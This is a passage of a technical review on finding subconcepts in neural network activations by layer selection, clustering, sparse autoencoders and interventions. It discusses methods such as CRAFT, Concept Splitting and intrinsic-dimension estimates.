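In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 ImageNet classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven large categories. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the depth, then fell towards the output. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate stayed almost flat. The researchers treat values above about 20 as lower bounds because the method underestimates high dimensions.

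They also found that networks with a lower estimate at the last hidden layer made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94). The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet. This correlation is across networks at one layer, so it is not evidence that the layer with the lowest estimate is best for clustering. In a classifier, choosing the layer with the lowest estimate would usually mean choosing one near the output, where collapse is most likely.

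In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) propose using the layer where the estimated intrinsic dimension reaches a local minimum after its first peak, for transformers trained without labels. In three sizes of iGPT, which learns to predict the next colour in an image, the estimate peaked at between 25 and 32, then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network. They report that layers near this minimum best reflected the ImageNet classes, although the models were trained without those labels. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, the estimate settled on a long plateau after the peak, so the rule gives a range of layers.

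The rule is unlikely to help with ordinary classifiers, whose estimates usually keep falling until the output. A fixed depth such as 40% may not transfer between subjects either. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) found that the peak came noticeably earlier in networks trained on medical images than in those trained on natural images.

A more basic objection is that the estimates may not measure intrinsic dimension at all. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that most standard layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. They prove that such a layer can't raise the intrinsic dimension. Roughly, it can bend a curve but can't turn it into a surface. Yet the estimates rise in early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise within single ImageNet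 classes and in three language models. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, not even with a consistent bias.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains how stretched data can make an estimate of dimension too low. For example, if 100 random points lie on a two-dimensional strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbouring points are about 10 units apart along the strip. The width hardly affects the distances, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension has not changed.

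*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) accepts this distinction and uses such curves to study the geometry of activations instead of their true dimension. Valeriani and colleagues' rule could still hold even if the curves don't measure true dimension, because it relies on an observed match between the minimum and the class information. But without a theory of why the match occurs, there is less reason to expect it in other models. Their ImageNet test also covered classes from across the dataset, not subclasses of one broad class.

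### Counting density peaks

The algorithm of Doimo and colleagues offers another label-free score, the number of separate density peaks at each layer. It merges peak α into a neighbouring peak β if

log ρ_α − log ρ_αβ < 2Z √((4k + 2)/(k(k + 1)))

Here ρ_α is the density at the top of peak α, ρ_αβ is the density at the highest point of the dip between the peaks, k is the number of neighbours used to estimate density, and Z sets the level of confidence. With k = 30, a peak must be about 2.1 times as dense as the dip to remain separate if Z = 1, and about 4.3 times if Z = 2.

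Unlike k-means, this algorithm can leave the data undivided, as it did at layer 34 of ResNet-152. A layer with only one peak for a broad class is a poor candidate for density-based clustering. However, the number of peaks doesn't indicate what they represent. ResNet-152 had the most peaks near the output, where they matched its training labels.

The method also depends on the intrinsic dimension, d. Density is proportional to 1/rᵈ, where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour. One point is twice as dense as another if its k-th neighbour is about 7% closer when d is 10, but only 0.7% closer when d is 100. An error in d can therefore change the number of peaks, so Schulte and Rügamer's objection still partly applies to this score.

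### CRAFT

Some methods avoid choosing a single layer. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, argue that any layer fixed in advance will merge some concepts, because different concepts merge at different depths. Their method starts at a late layer and moves to an earlier one only for concepts that people can't interpret:

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong.
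2. Take random crops of these images, resize them and run them through the model. Record the activations at a late layer, averaged over positions. This gives a matrix A with one row per crop and no negative numbers.
3. Approximate A as the product of two smaller matrices, U and Wᵀ, which also have no negative numbers. The method does this by minimising ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², the squared error of the approximation.
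4. Each column of W is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one crop. Look at the crops with the highest values for each concept.
5. If concept j is unclear, select the 10% of crops with the highest values of Uᵢⱼ.
6. Record the activations of these crops at an earlier layer and factorise them in the same way. The new directions are candidate subconcepts.

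CRAFT factorises activations rather than partitioning them. Suppose a layer has three units, and the directions for "water" and "boat" are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (2, 2, 3) is then one part water and one part boat, but k-means would have to put it in a single cluster. In matrix form, k-means minimises the same squared error but requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) treats both kinds of method as dictionary learning, which rewrites data in terms of a learned set of vectors.

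The groups selected in step 5 can overlap too. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts, so if each concept's group contains 10% of the crops, the average crop belongs to 2.5 groups. Sorting whole images into groups that don't overlap still requires a clustering step.

### Human tests of CRAFT

Fel and colleagues tested the second factorisation on 73 volunteers, of whom 36 worked in machine learning and 37 had no expertise in it. In the intruder test, participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each person did this 15 times for concepts and 15 times for subconcepts.

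In the other test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its subconcepts, and chose which of the two groups it fitted better. Each person made 15 choices, and someone guessing at random would choose the subconcept about half the time.

| Result | Experts (36) | Non-experts (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the intruder among subconcepts | 74.81% (p = 0.18) | 67.03% (p = 0.043) |
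| Preferred the subconcept | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 74.95% (p < 0.001) |

The intruder test gives only modest support for going back a layer. Experts improved by 25 correct answers out of 540, which could easily be chance. Non-experts improved by a similar amount, but their result just reached the usual threshold for significance, so the results don't show that the method helps one group more than the other.

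The preference for subconcepts is much clearer, but a smaller group will often suit its members better than a larger one. If someone divided photographs of boats by the colour of the sky, people would probably prefer the smaller groups too. Neither test compared the earlier layer with a second factorisation at the original layer, so the improvement may come from dividing the crops more finely, whichever layer is used.

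A separate experiment, which didn't test the choice of layer, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's decisions on new images. On a model that distinguished huskies from wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the final session, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. On two species of fox, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations did worse than people without explanations, at 49.4% compared with 58.8%.

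Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts mostly reflected colour and were very different from those found in the trained network, so training had contributed to the original concepts. People using CRAFT still have to decide which concepts are unclear and which earlier layer to use.

### Weighting several layers

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, cluster several layers separately and then combine the results. At each layer, a small network compresses the activations, and a clustering algorithm gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster. The clusters then predict the image's label:

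p(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | zₖ) p(zₖ | x)

Here p(zₖ | x) is the probability that image x belongs to cluster k, and p(y | zₖ) is how often label y occurs in that cluster in the training data. The final prediction is a weighted average over the layers. Liu and Arık scale the compressed vectors from every layer to the same length so that layers with large activations don't dominate comparisons between images.

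Combined clusters from four layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 15 clusters per layer, predicted the true label with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the classifier itself. Their predictions matched the classifier's on 92.3% of test images. For a network trained on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the predictions matched only 61% of the time.

Scoring clusters by how well they match the classifier's answers is a poor test for subconcepts. If two clusters of horses both predict "horse" with certainty, merging them changes no prediction. The last of the four layers sometimes divided a class, for example by grouping horses whose whole bodies faced the same way, but such divisions don't raise the score.

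Liu and Arık also asked 18 people which training image looked most like a test image, using the CIFAR-100 network. In each of 316 trials, people chose from 12 images, three from each of four sources:

| Source | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Nearest images using several layers | 130 |
| Nearest images using the penultimate layer | 56 |
| Random images of the same subclass | 117 |
| Random images of the predicted broad class | 13 |

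The multi-layer images won more than twice as often as those from the penultimate layer, but the question was about visual similarity, which favours layers that register colour and shape. A search for breeds or diseases might need later layers. Liu and Arık found that extra weight on early layers gave images with similar colours and shapes, while extra weight on late layers gave images of the same class. They recommend equal weights in most cases. The user still has to decide what counts as similar, and must choose several weights instead of one layer.

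### Linking concepts across layers

The Visual Concept Connectome keeps the layers separate and measures how concepts at one layer contribute to concepts at a later one. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build it in three steps:

1. **Divide each image into segments.** Starting at the deepest selected layer, the method clusters positions in the image by their activations. It then divides each segment further at the next layer down, and continues towards the input.
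2. **Find the concepts at each layer.** It runs each segment through the model on its own, with the rest of the image blacked out. It clusters the resulting activations into 25 groups with k-means and discards groups that are too small.
3. **Link the concepts.** For an earlier and a later concept, it takes the segments belonging to the later one. The strength of the link is the share of these segments for which a small shift towards the earlier concept would bring the later activation closer to the later concept's centre.

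A link might connect "wheel" and "road" at one layer to "wheel on a road" at the next. Kowal and colleagues compare each link with results from random images and drop the links that aren't statistically significant.

At the last selected layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, this method still separated a real subclass of the class "jay", blue jays, from other jays. More often, the last layer had only about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, 30–40% of the way through the network.

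The method may partly explain the fall to two concepts. In the last of four selected layers of ResNet-50, the average segment covered 48% of the image, so each image had only about two segments. Segments were much smaller in earlier layers, so k-means had more kinds of image part to find. The counts are therefore weak evidence that late layers keep only two distinctions within a class. Also, an object and its background appear in the same photograph, so they aren't subclasses of the image's class.

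Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for selecting layers. Using every layer avoids having to choose but takes an average of 36 hours per class, compared with 15 minutes for four layers. They also use silhouettes to set the number of segments and report that this works well in practice.

### A procedure

If some subclass labels are available, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose four to six layers spread across the network, including the penultimate one. Pool and normalise their activations in the same way.
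2. Take held-out images from one broad class and cluster them at each layer, trying several numbers of clusters.
3. Label the subclasses of a few hundred of these images. Use half of the labelled images to calculate AMI at each layer, for both the trained network and an untrained copy.
4. Set aside layers where the trained network scores no better than the untrained one.
5. Cluster random subsets of the images to check stability. If the claim is about a type of network and not one model, repeat the clustering on a second training run. Drop layers where the groups change almost completely.
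6. Choose the remaining layer with the highest AMI, and report its score on the other half of the labelled images.
7. If a cluster is hard to interpret, try clustering its members again at an earlier layer, as CRAFT does with crops. For comparison, also divide them again at the original layer.

Without labels, no score described here can reliably choose the layer. Stability can rule out some layers. People can then take an intruder test on clusters from the remaining layers, without knowing which layer each cluster came from. If two layers give different but coherent clusters, the experimenter should report both.

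The procedure can fail when the labelled subclasses are a poor guide to the unlabelled ones. Dog breeds may cluster best at a late layer, while a watermark in the corner of the photographs may form clear clusters only at an early one. The procedure can also choose a layer where the clustering misses rare subclasses. A subclass that makes up 1% of the images will appear about twice in a sample of 200, so missing it hardly changes the AMI.

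Step 4 can also discard a layer that matters, because the model's decisions may depend on a feature, such as colour, that was already easy to cluster before training. If every layer fails step 4, a linear probe trained on the labelled images may still find the subclasses, but a few hundred labels may be too few for a layer with thousands of units.

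## When a cluster counts as a subconcept

K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so getting clusters isn't evidence that a model has subconcepts. The activations may vary continuously, with no gap where the algorithm put its boundary. Attributes may overlap, so one input belongs in several groups. The groups may also come from how someone collected the data, or from a distinction that the model represents but doesn't use.

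### Dividing a line

Suppose the activations of one broad class are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. There are no groups, but k-means with two clusters will cut the line at 0.5, and the average silhouette will be about 0.63. The two dog breeds in the earlier example were distinct, yet their average silhouette was only 0.25 in a layer of 10 units. The silhouette is also undefined for a single cluster, so a method that picks the number of clusters with the highest silhouette will always split a class, even one with no subdivisions.

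A better check is to run the same clustering on artificial data with no groups. The gap statistic does this using W(k), the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres when there are k clusters:

Gap(k) = average log W(k) for the artificial data − log W(k) for the real data

The artificial points are usually spread evenly over the range of the real ones. Splitting evenly spread points into two halves reduces W by 75%. In the example above, W therefore falls by the same proportion for the real and artificial data, and the gap statistic favours one cluster. If half the real points were instead near 0.1 and half near 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group, W would fall by 99.75%, far more than for the artificial data.

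The answer depends on which artificial data are used. Another option is to draw them from a single Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the real points. Cutting a one-dimensional Gaussian in two reduces W by 64%, less than cutting the evenly filled line does, so by this test the line would seem to have groups. If clustering reduces W more for the real points than for one kind of ungrouped data, that rules out only that kind.

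A dip in density between two clusters is more direct evidence that they are separate. The density-peak algorithm of Doimo and colleagues requires one before it treats two peaks as separate clusters. The best place to look for the dip is in images not used for clustering, because with thousands of units and few images, some direction will show a gap by chance.

### A radio receiver without clusters

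In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), Tuononen, Vu and colleagues looked for clusters in DeepRx, a network that works out the transmitted bits from a received radio signal. They began with the method of Bäuerle and colleagues, which averages the activations in each channel and clusters the averages with HDBSCAN. They also tried a version that compares the whole distribution of activations in each channel.

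With the settings that Bäuerle and colleagues recommend, the original method left 59–97% of the signals unclustered, and the new version had the same problem. For ImageNet photographs in a ResNet-50, the original method left out 73–95%. Bäuerle and colleagues didn't report the unclustered share, so their interpretable clusters may describe only a small part of the data.

Tuononen and colleagues then chose settings that would cluster as many signals as possible, and nearly all the clustered signals fell into one group. The original method produced one cluster of 38,373 signals and two others of 7 and 6. The new version produced one cluster of 33,063 and seven others of 5 to 14 each. The two results scored 0.06 and 0.01 on an index of cluster quality that runs from −1 to 1. Standard HDBSCAN software doesn't return a single cluster by default, so the tiny groups may only be a result of that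 setting.

In two-dimensional UMAP plots, however, the signals formed a continuous band ordered from low to high signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. This makes physical sense, because conventional receivers also adjust to noise gradually, with no threshold. DeepRx evidently represents the ratio, but dividing the signals at a particular value, such as 10 decibels, would be arbitrary.

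UMAP can also break a continuous band into pieces. When Tuononen and colleagues used it to reduce the last layer to five dimensions, HDBSCAN returned 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN returned 139 clusters, which were easier to interpret because some corresponded to the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise range. GEORGE often applies UMAP before clustering, so some of its clusters may also be pieces of a continuous band. The evidence for the continuum comes from UMAP plots too, but this kind of error adds gaps, so it would not make separate clusters look continuous.

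Tuononen and colleagues tested the clusters indirectly, using signals with much longer echoes than those in training. The original method assigned 15.6% of these signals to a cluster, while the new version assigned only two signals. The new version also assigned fewer ordinary test signals to a cluster (79.0%, compared with 91.8%). Almost all the clustered training signals were in one group, so this test shows whether a new signal resembles the training data, not whether the training data have natural divisions.

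For a quantity that varies continuously, predicting its value from the activations makes more sense than looking for clusters. Tuononen and colleagues tried this with the speed of the receiving device and with delay spread, a measure of how spread out a signal's echoes are in time. Both predictions failed on new signals. DeepRx apparently works across different speeds and delay spreads without representing either quantity in an easily readable form.

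### Near and distant cars

It is harder to tell whether cars at different distances form separate groups. Many methods represent a concept such as "car" by a single direction in activation space, which averages out any subconcepts. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, instead calculated a separate direction for each image. Their method starts from an image in which someone has marked the pixels that belong to a car. It then finds a weight vₖ for each channel so that the weighted sum

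P = Σₖ vₖfₖ(x)

matches the marked area as closely as possible. Here fₖ(x) is the grid of activations for channel k, enlarged to fit the image. The list of weights is the image's local concept embedding.

When Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the embeddings of cars with Ward's method, they found clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars in several networks. They could also use a cluster's average weights to mark cars in images. This is good evidence that the networks represent near and distant cars differently, but weaker evidence for three distinct kinds, because distance is continuous and they chose by hand where to cut the tree of merges. If embeddings of cars halfway between "near" and "middle" are as common as the others, the boundary is arbitrary.

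Some embeddings also combine several cars, because each image has one marked area for all its cars. A photograph of a near car and a distant one, for example, gets a single set of weights for both.

Mikriukov and colleagues also used a method that chooses the number of clusters automatically. It reduces the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters. It then keeps the mixture with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

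BIC = p log n − 2 log L

Here p is the number of parameters in the mixture, n is the number of points and L is the likelihood of the data under the mixture. BIC favours an extra cluster only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for its parameters. Unlike the silhouette, BIC can favour a single cluster. But it counts Gaussians, and a continuous shape may need several. For example, one Gaussian can't exactly fit points spread evenly along a line. The improvement in fit from adding a second grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so with enough points BIC will favour dividing the line.

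### Splitting a neuron's top examples

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, applied clustering to single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The inputs that activate a neuron most take the place of a broad class:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and record the activations of its whole layer for each one.
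2. Merge nearby images into clusters, stopping when the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold.
3. Run k-means with that number of clusters. Remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations in each remaining cluster to get a direction.

In a late layer of Inception V3, this method split one neuron's images into apples and sports. It left the images for another neuron, which responded to elliptical shapes, in a single cluster. For a third neuron, which responded to underwater scenes, one threshold separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral, while a higher one merged them. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that thinking of concepts as varying continuously may help.

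They also gave eight people, three of them specialists, an intruder test like the one for CRAFT. Everyone found every intruder, but the test had only four questions.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest examples can create a false gap between clusters. Suppose some property of the images varies continuously from −10 to 10, and a neuron responds strongly at both ends but weakly in the middle. Its top 100 images will come from the two ends and form two clear clusters, even if the dataset has images at every value in between. Adding images that activate the neuron less strongly would show whether the gap is real. A false gap is hardly a concern for apples and sports, but it could be for scuba divers and coral.

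### Onions and carrots

Overlapping attributes cause a different problem, because ordinary clustering puts each image in exactly one group. Suppose a two-unit layer has activations (4, 0) for images of onions, (0, 4) for carrots and (4, 4) for images with both. If the three kinds of image are equally common, k-means with two clusters will put the mixed images with either the onions or the carrots. Both options give the same total squared distance, so the choice is arbitrary.

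Three clusters would separate all three kinds of image, but then no single cluster would mean "contains onions", because the images with onions would be split between two clusters. With five vegetables there are 31 possible combinations, and many would have too few images to form a cluster.

A sparse autoencoder can avoid this problem by representing an activation vector as a sum of features. It could represent (4, 4) as 4 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with the onion and carrot features both active.

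### Concept Splitting

Hill and colleagues use sparse autoencoders in this way in a method called Concept Splitting. It starts from a concept embedding model, which learns from two kinds of label. In their kitchen dataset, for example, one label gives the recipe and others give broad concepts such as "contains vegetables". For each concept, the model computes one vector c⁺ that represents the concept as present, another vector c⁻ that represents it as absent, and a probability p that it is present. It combines them into the concept's embedding:

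c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

A linear layer then predicts the recipe from the embeddings of all the concepts. Each embedding has 16 numbers, while the concept label is just a yes or no, so there is room for details such as which vegetables are present. Concept Splitting looks for those details in five steps:

1. Run the training images through the model and store the embedding and probability for each concept.
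2. Separate the images in which the model judges the concept to be present (p > 0.5) from the rest.
3. Train one sparse autoencoder on each set of embeddings.
4. Turn each feature into a new yes-or-no label, with "yes" for the images that activate it.
5. Train a new model, called a HiCEM, with the original labels and the new ones.

The second step keeps the difference between "present" and "absent" from dominating the results. It also allows subconcepts in both sets. If the digits run from 0 to 6 and the concept is "greater than 3", the "present" set contains 4, 5 and 6, and the "absent" set contains 0, 1, 2 and 3.

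The autoencoders have 12,288 features, of which about 32 are active at a time. That limit is a weak constraint here, because 16 suitable features are enough to reproduce any list of 16 numbers exactly.

The clustering version replaces the autoencoders with TURTLE. It clusters the embeddings of two concept embedding models at once, one built on CLIP and the other on DINOv2, using only images where the two models agree about the concept. It chooses the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which requires at least two clusters, so it always splits the concept.

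### Recovering known subconcepts

To test the method, Hill and colleagues held back the labels of some known subconcepts. They matched each subconcept to the autoencoder feature that predicted it best, if the AUC was above 0.7, and discarded the unmatched features. The table gives the final HiCEM's average AUC for recognising the matched subconcepts in test images. The control is a HiCEM with the same structure that never received the discovered labels.

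| Dataset | Example of a subconcept | Control | Autoencoder | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | The first digit is 6 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Coloured shapes | The shape is a square | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Birds | The wings are blue | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Artificial kitchens | Contains onions | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On a fifth dataset, of animals, the autoencoder version scored 0.88 and the control 0.73.

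Clustering did slightly better for digits and shapes, where the subconcepts exclude each other, and slightly worse for kitchens, where they overlap. This pattern is expected, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clustering version also used a second network and a different matching rule, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the algorithms alone.

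The scores cover only features that matched a known subconcept. The others may be meaningless or may be real subconcepts that nobody had listed, so the results don't show how often a discovered feature is a subconcept.

When Hill and colleagues also tried the autoencoder version on ideal embeddings, with a separate entry for each digit, the score rose from 0.93 to 1.00. The errors on digits therefore come mostly from the original model's embeddings, not from the method used to split them.

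The main-task labels gave the models more information about the subconcepts than the broad concept labels did. In the digit dataset, the main task is to add the two digits, which requires knowing more than whether each one is greater than 3. In the shape dataset, each of the 48 classes specifies the shape, its colour and the background colour, so a model has to recognise squares to identify the right class, even though it has no separate label for "square". By contrast, a classifier trained only to recognise dogs doesn't need to distinguish breeds. These results are therefore good evidence that embeddings keep details the main task requires, but weaker evidence about details that none of the labels require.

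### The user study

Hill and colleagues didn't have labels for the subconcepts in ImageNet, so they asked 20 people to judge the subconcepts they discovered. The model's broad concepts were 55 categories such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle". To name each subconcept, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise its images from their CLIP vectors. They then gave the classifier the CLIP vectors of 20,000 common words and kept the word with the highest score.

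| Question | Discovered subconcepts | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Is this word an example of the broad concept? | 60.6% yes, 7.3% "the same" | 3.8% yes, 0.2% "the same" |
| Does this image show the named subconcept? | 54.8% yes | 0.9% yes |

Hill and colleagues count "the same" as a success, which raises the first result from 60.6% to 67.9%. But a subconcept that means the same as its broad concept doesn't divide it, so the lower figure is more relevant.

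The control for the second question was easy to beat because it used random images from the whole of ImageNet. If the subconcept is "ships", those images will rarely show one, and much less often than random images of vehicles would. Control images from the same broad concept would have tested the subdivision itself. Some of the "no" answers (38.7% of the total) could also have come from coherent groups with badly chosen names.

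### Correcting a subconcept

A HiCEM lets people correct its subconcepts while it is classifying an image. Its vector for a present concept is a weighted sum over the subconcepts:

c⁺ = Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of subconcept j and cⱼ is its vector. If the model misses the onions in a kitchen, a person can set the probability of onions to 1, and the model will predict the recipe again.

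These corrections usually improved accuracy on the main task, though some had no effect or slightly reduced it. In the control HiCEM, they could reduce accuracy. On birds and kitchens, they helped more than the same corrections in an ordinary concept embedding model trained with the discovered labels.

However, marking onions as present also sets the probabilities of all the other vegetables to 0. If the kitchen has onions and carrots, the correction marks the carrots as absent, even though the autoencoder can represent both at once.

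The corrections also apply to the new HiCEM, which was trained with the discovered subconcepts as labels. They show that the subconcepts are useful for the task and that the HiCEM uses them. Showing that the original model used them too would require changing that model's embeddings.

### Red apples and green apples

In *Digging Deeper* (March 2026), Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik extended the method to a third level. They used an autoencoder with 4,096 main features, each with 512 subfeatures that can be active only when the main feature is active. A main feature might represent apples, and one of its subfeatures might represent red apples.

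They tested this on a new version of the kitchen dataset with five kinds of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. Most kinds matched a discovered subfeature. The average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for kinds of ingredient. Some recipes require particular kinds, so distinguishing them again helps with the main task.

Corrections were less reliable than in the first study. Some reduced accuracy, particularly on the new kitchens, and the researchers suspect that the discovered labels were inaccurate or biased. With about 2.1 million subfeatures (4,096 × 512) and only 10,000 training images, one can easily match a known subconcept in the training data by chance. The AUC on test images is more informative because it excludes these chance matches.

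### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders avoid the overlap problem but have other faults. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides a feature of a smaller one into several narrower features. A single "apple" feature might become separate features for red and green apples. The size of the autoencoder therefore affects how finely it divides a concept, much as the number of clusters does in clustering, and neither shows how finely the model itself divides that concept.

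The other is absorption, which affects concepts that contain one another. Suppose images of vegetables have a direction v in their activations, and images of onions have v + o. The natural solution is a "vegetable" feature with direction v and an "onion" feature with direction o, both active for onions. But the autoencoder can also reproduce an onion image as

(1 − δ)v + (o + δv)

for any δ between 0 and 1. The first term is the "vegetable" feature with a reduced activation, and the second is an "onion" feature that has taken over part of v. The reproduction is equally good for every δ, but the two activations add up to 2 − δ. Autoencoders that penalise this total will favour δ = 1, where the "vegetable" feature is off for onions.

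*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a family of autoencoders, greater absorption lowers the penalty without making the reproduction worse, provided that the narrower concept sometimes occurs. Someone inspecting the "vegetable" feature could then conclude that the model doesn't treat onions as vegetables, when the autoencoder has only moved that information elsewhere.

Concept Splitting reduces this risk for the broad concept by training on images that contain it, but "apple" and "red apple" can still interfere with each other. The autoencoder with main features and subfeatures should help, because a subfeature can't be active when its main feature is off.

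### Artefacts of data collection

A cluster can be real and still be unrelated to the kinds of thing the experimenter wants to find. If a classifier for collapsed lungs represents chest drains, then drains are one of its subconcepts, and probably one that a hospital would want to know about. But a chest drain is not a type of collapsed lung, so it would be a mistake to describe the cluster as a form of the disease.

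This mistake is easy to make when a property of the images is correlated with how someone collected them. In this invented example, two hospitals each supply 100 X-rays. Hospital A has 80 severe cases and 20 mild ones, while hospital B has 20 severe cases and 80 mild ones. The table gives the share of each group that falls in cluster 1:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 88% |
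| Hospital B | 12% | 10% |
| Both hospitals | 74% | 26% |

The cluster mainly represents the hospital or something specific to its images, such as the scanner, because severity makes a difference of only 2 percentage points within each hospital. The bottom row alone would suggest that the cluster represents severe disease. To compare images within each hospital, the experimenter must know which hospital each image came from.

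A gap between clusters can also come from how the data were collected rather than from the model. If half the photographs of dogs are portraits taken from 2 metres and the rest come from security cameras 15 metres away, the activations may form two clusters even if the network's response changes smoothly with distance. Adding photographs taken from 5 or 10 metres would test this. If their activations fill the space between the clusters, the gap came from the sample.

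Backgrounds are another common source of misleading clusters. The local concept embeddings of Mikriukov and colleagues are weights that separate an object from the rest of its image, so they depend on both. A cat on a sofa may need different weights from a cat in front of a monitor, even if the network represents the cats in the same way. This is useful for finding similar scenes, but it means that cats may be grouped by their backgrounds. Placing the same cats on several backgrounds would test this, although the edited images might be unlike those the network was trained on.

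Labelling errors can also affect the results. Mikriukov and colleagues found vehicles that had been marked as both a car and a truck. The two marked areas are almost identical, so their embeddings are too. The network therefore appears to confuse cars with trucks, when the error is in the labels.

### Clustering explanations

A model can also represent a distinction without using it. Such a distinction is still a subconcept under the definition used here, but it is not evidence about how the model reaches its answers. Clustering explanations of the model's outputs, instead of clustering its activations, is one way to focus on what the model uses.

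In the earlier example, huskies have activations of (5, 5), pugs have (5, −5), and the "dog" score is the value of the first unit. The two units therefore have weights of 1 and 0, and their contributions to the score are (5, 0) for both breeds. Clustering the activations separates huskies from pugs, but clustering the contributions doesn't.

Kage and Andreadis call their version of this idea "class introspection". They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a score. For each digit image, SHAP gave 784 contributions, one per pixel. They reduced these to five numbers with PCA, then clustered the images within each class by those numbers using DBSCAN.

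The classifier was a small, fully connected network that treated 1s and 8s as a single class, with 97.92% accuracy. The explanations for the merged class formed two clusters. As a control, Kage and Andreadis ran the same steps on the classes they hadn't merged, each of which generally formed one main cluster. This control is useful because it tests the method on data with no known groups, and few of the other studies include one.

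In the comparison with raw pixels described earlier, they tried a range of settings, but clustering the pixels never separated 1s from 8s. They also ran their own method on all 45 pairs of digits but give no overall score. They did not cluster the network's activations, so the comparison shows that explanations can work better than pixels but leaves open whether they work better than activations.

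The method is also sensitive to DBSCAN's distance setting, which determines which points count as neighbours. A poor choice can put a whole class into one cluster or mark most of it as noise. Pixel-based explanations also depend on where things are in the image. If a classifier recognises two dogs by their ears, but one has its head on the left and the other on the right, different pixels contribute and the explanations may fall into different clusters. Kage and Andreadis accept that their current version is unsuitable for complex photographs. Clustering the contributions of hidden units, as *DUNE* does, should be less sensitive to position.

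### Intervening on the model

Explanations estimate what contributed to an output, while an intervention changes the model's activations and measures what happens. For two clusters with centres μ₁ and μ₂, an experimenter can take an input from the first cluster, replace its activation vector h with

h + (μ₂ − μ₁)

and run the remaining layers. With the huskies and pugs, this turns (5, 5) into (5, −5) and the "dog" score stays at 5, so the classifier doesn't use the distinction for that score. If the score were instead the first unit plus 0.3 times the second, it would fall from 6.5 to 3.5.

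A change in the output doesn't prove that the model uses the property people see in the clusters. If most of the huskies were photographed on snow, μ₂ − μ₁ includes the difference between snow and grass, which could cause the whole effect. Calculating the centres from photographs with matched backgrounds would remove most of that difference. The new activation vector may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, especially if the shift is large. Trying smaller shifts helps, as does comparing the effect with that of shifts of the same length along other directions in which activations for dog photographs naturally vary.

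A lack of change is not conclusive either, because the distinction may affect an output the experimenter didn't measure. Husky features might leave the "dog" score unchanged but raise the "wolf" score. The experimenter should therefore check all the class scores and how often the classifier makes mistakes on each cluster.
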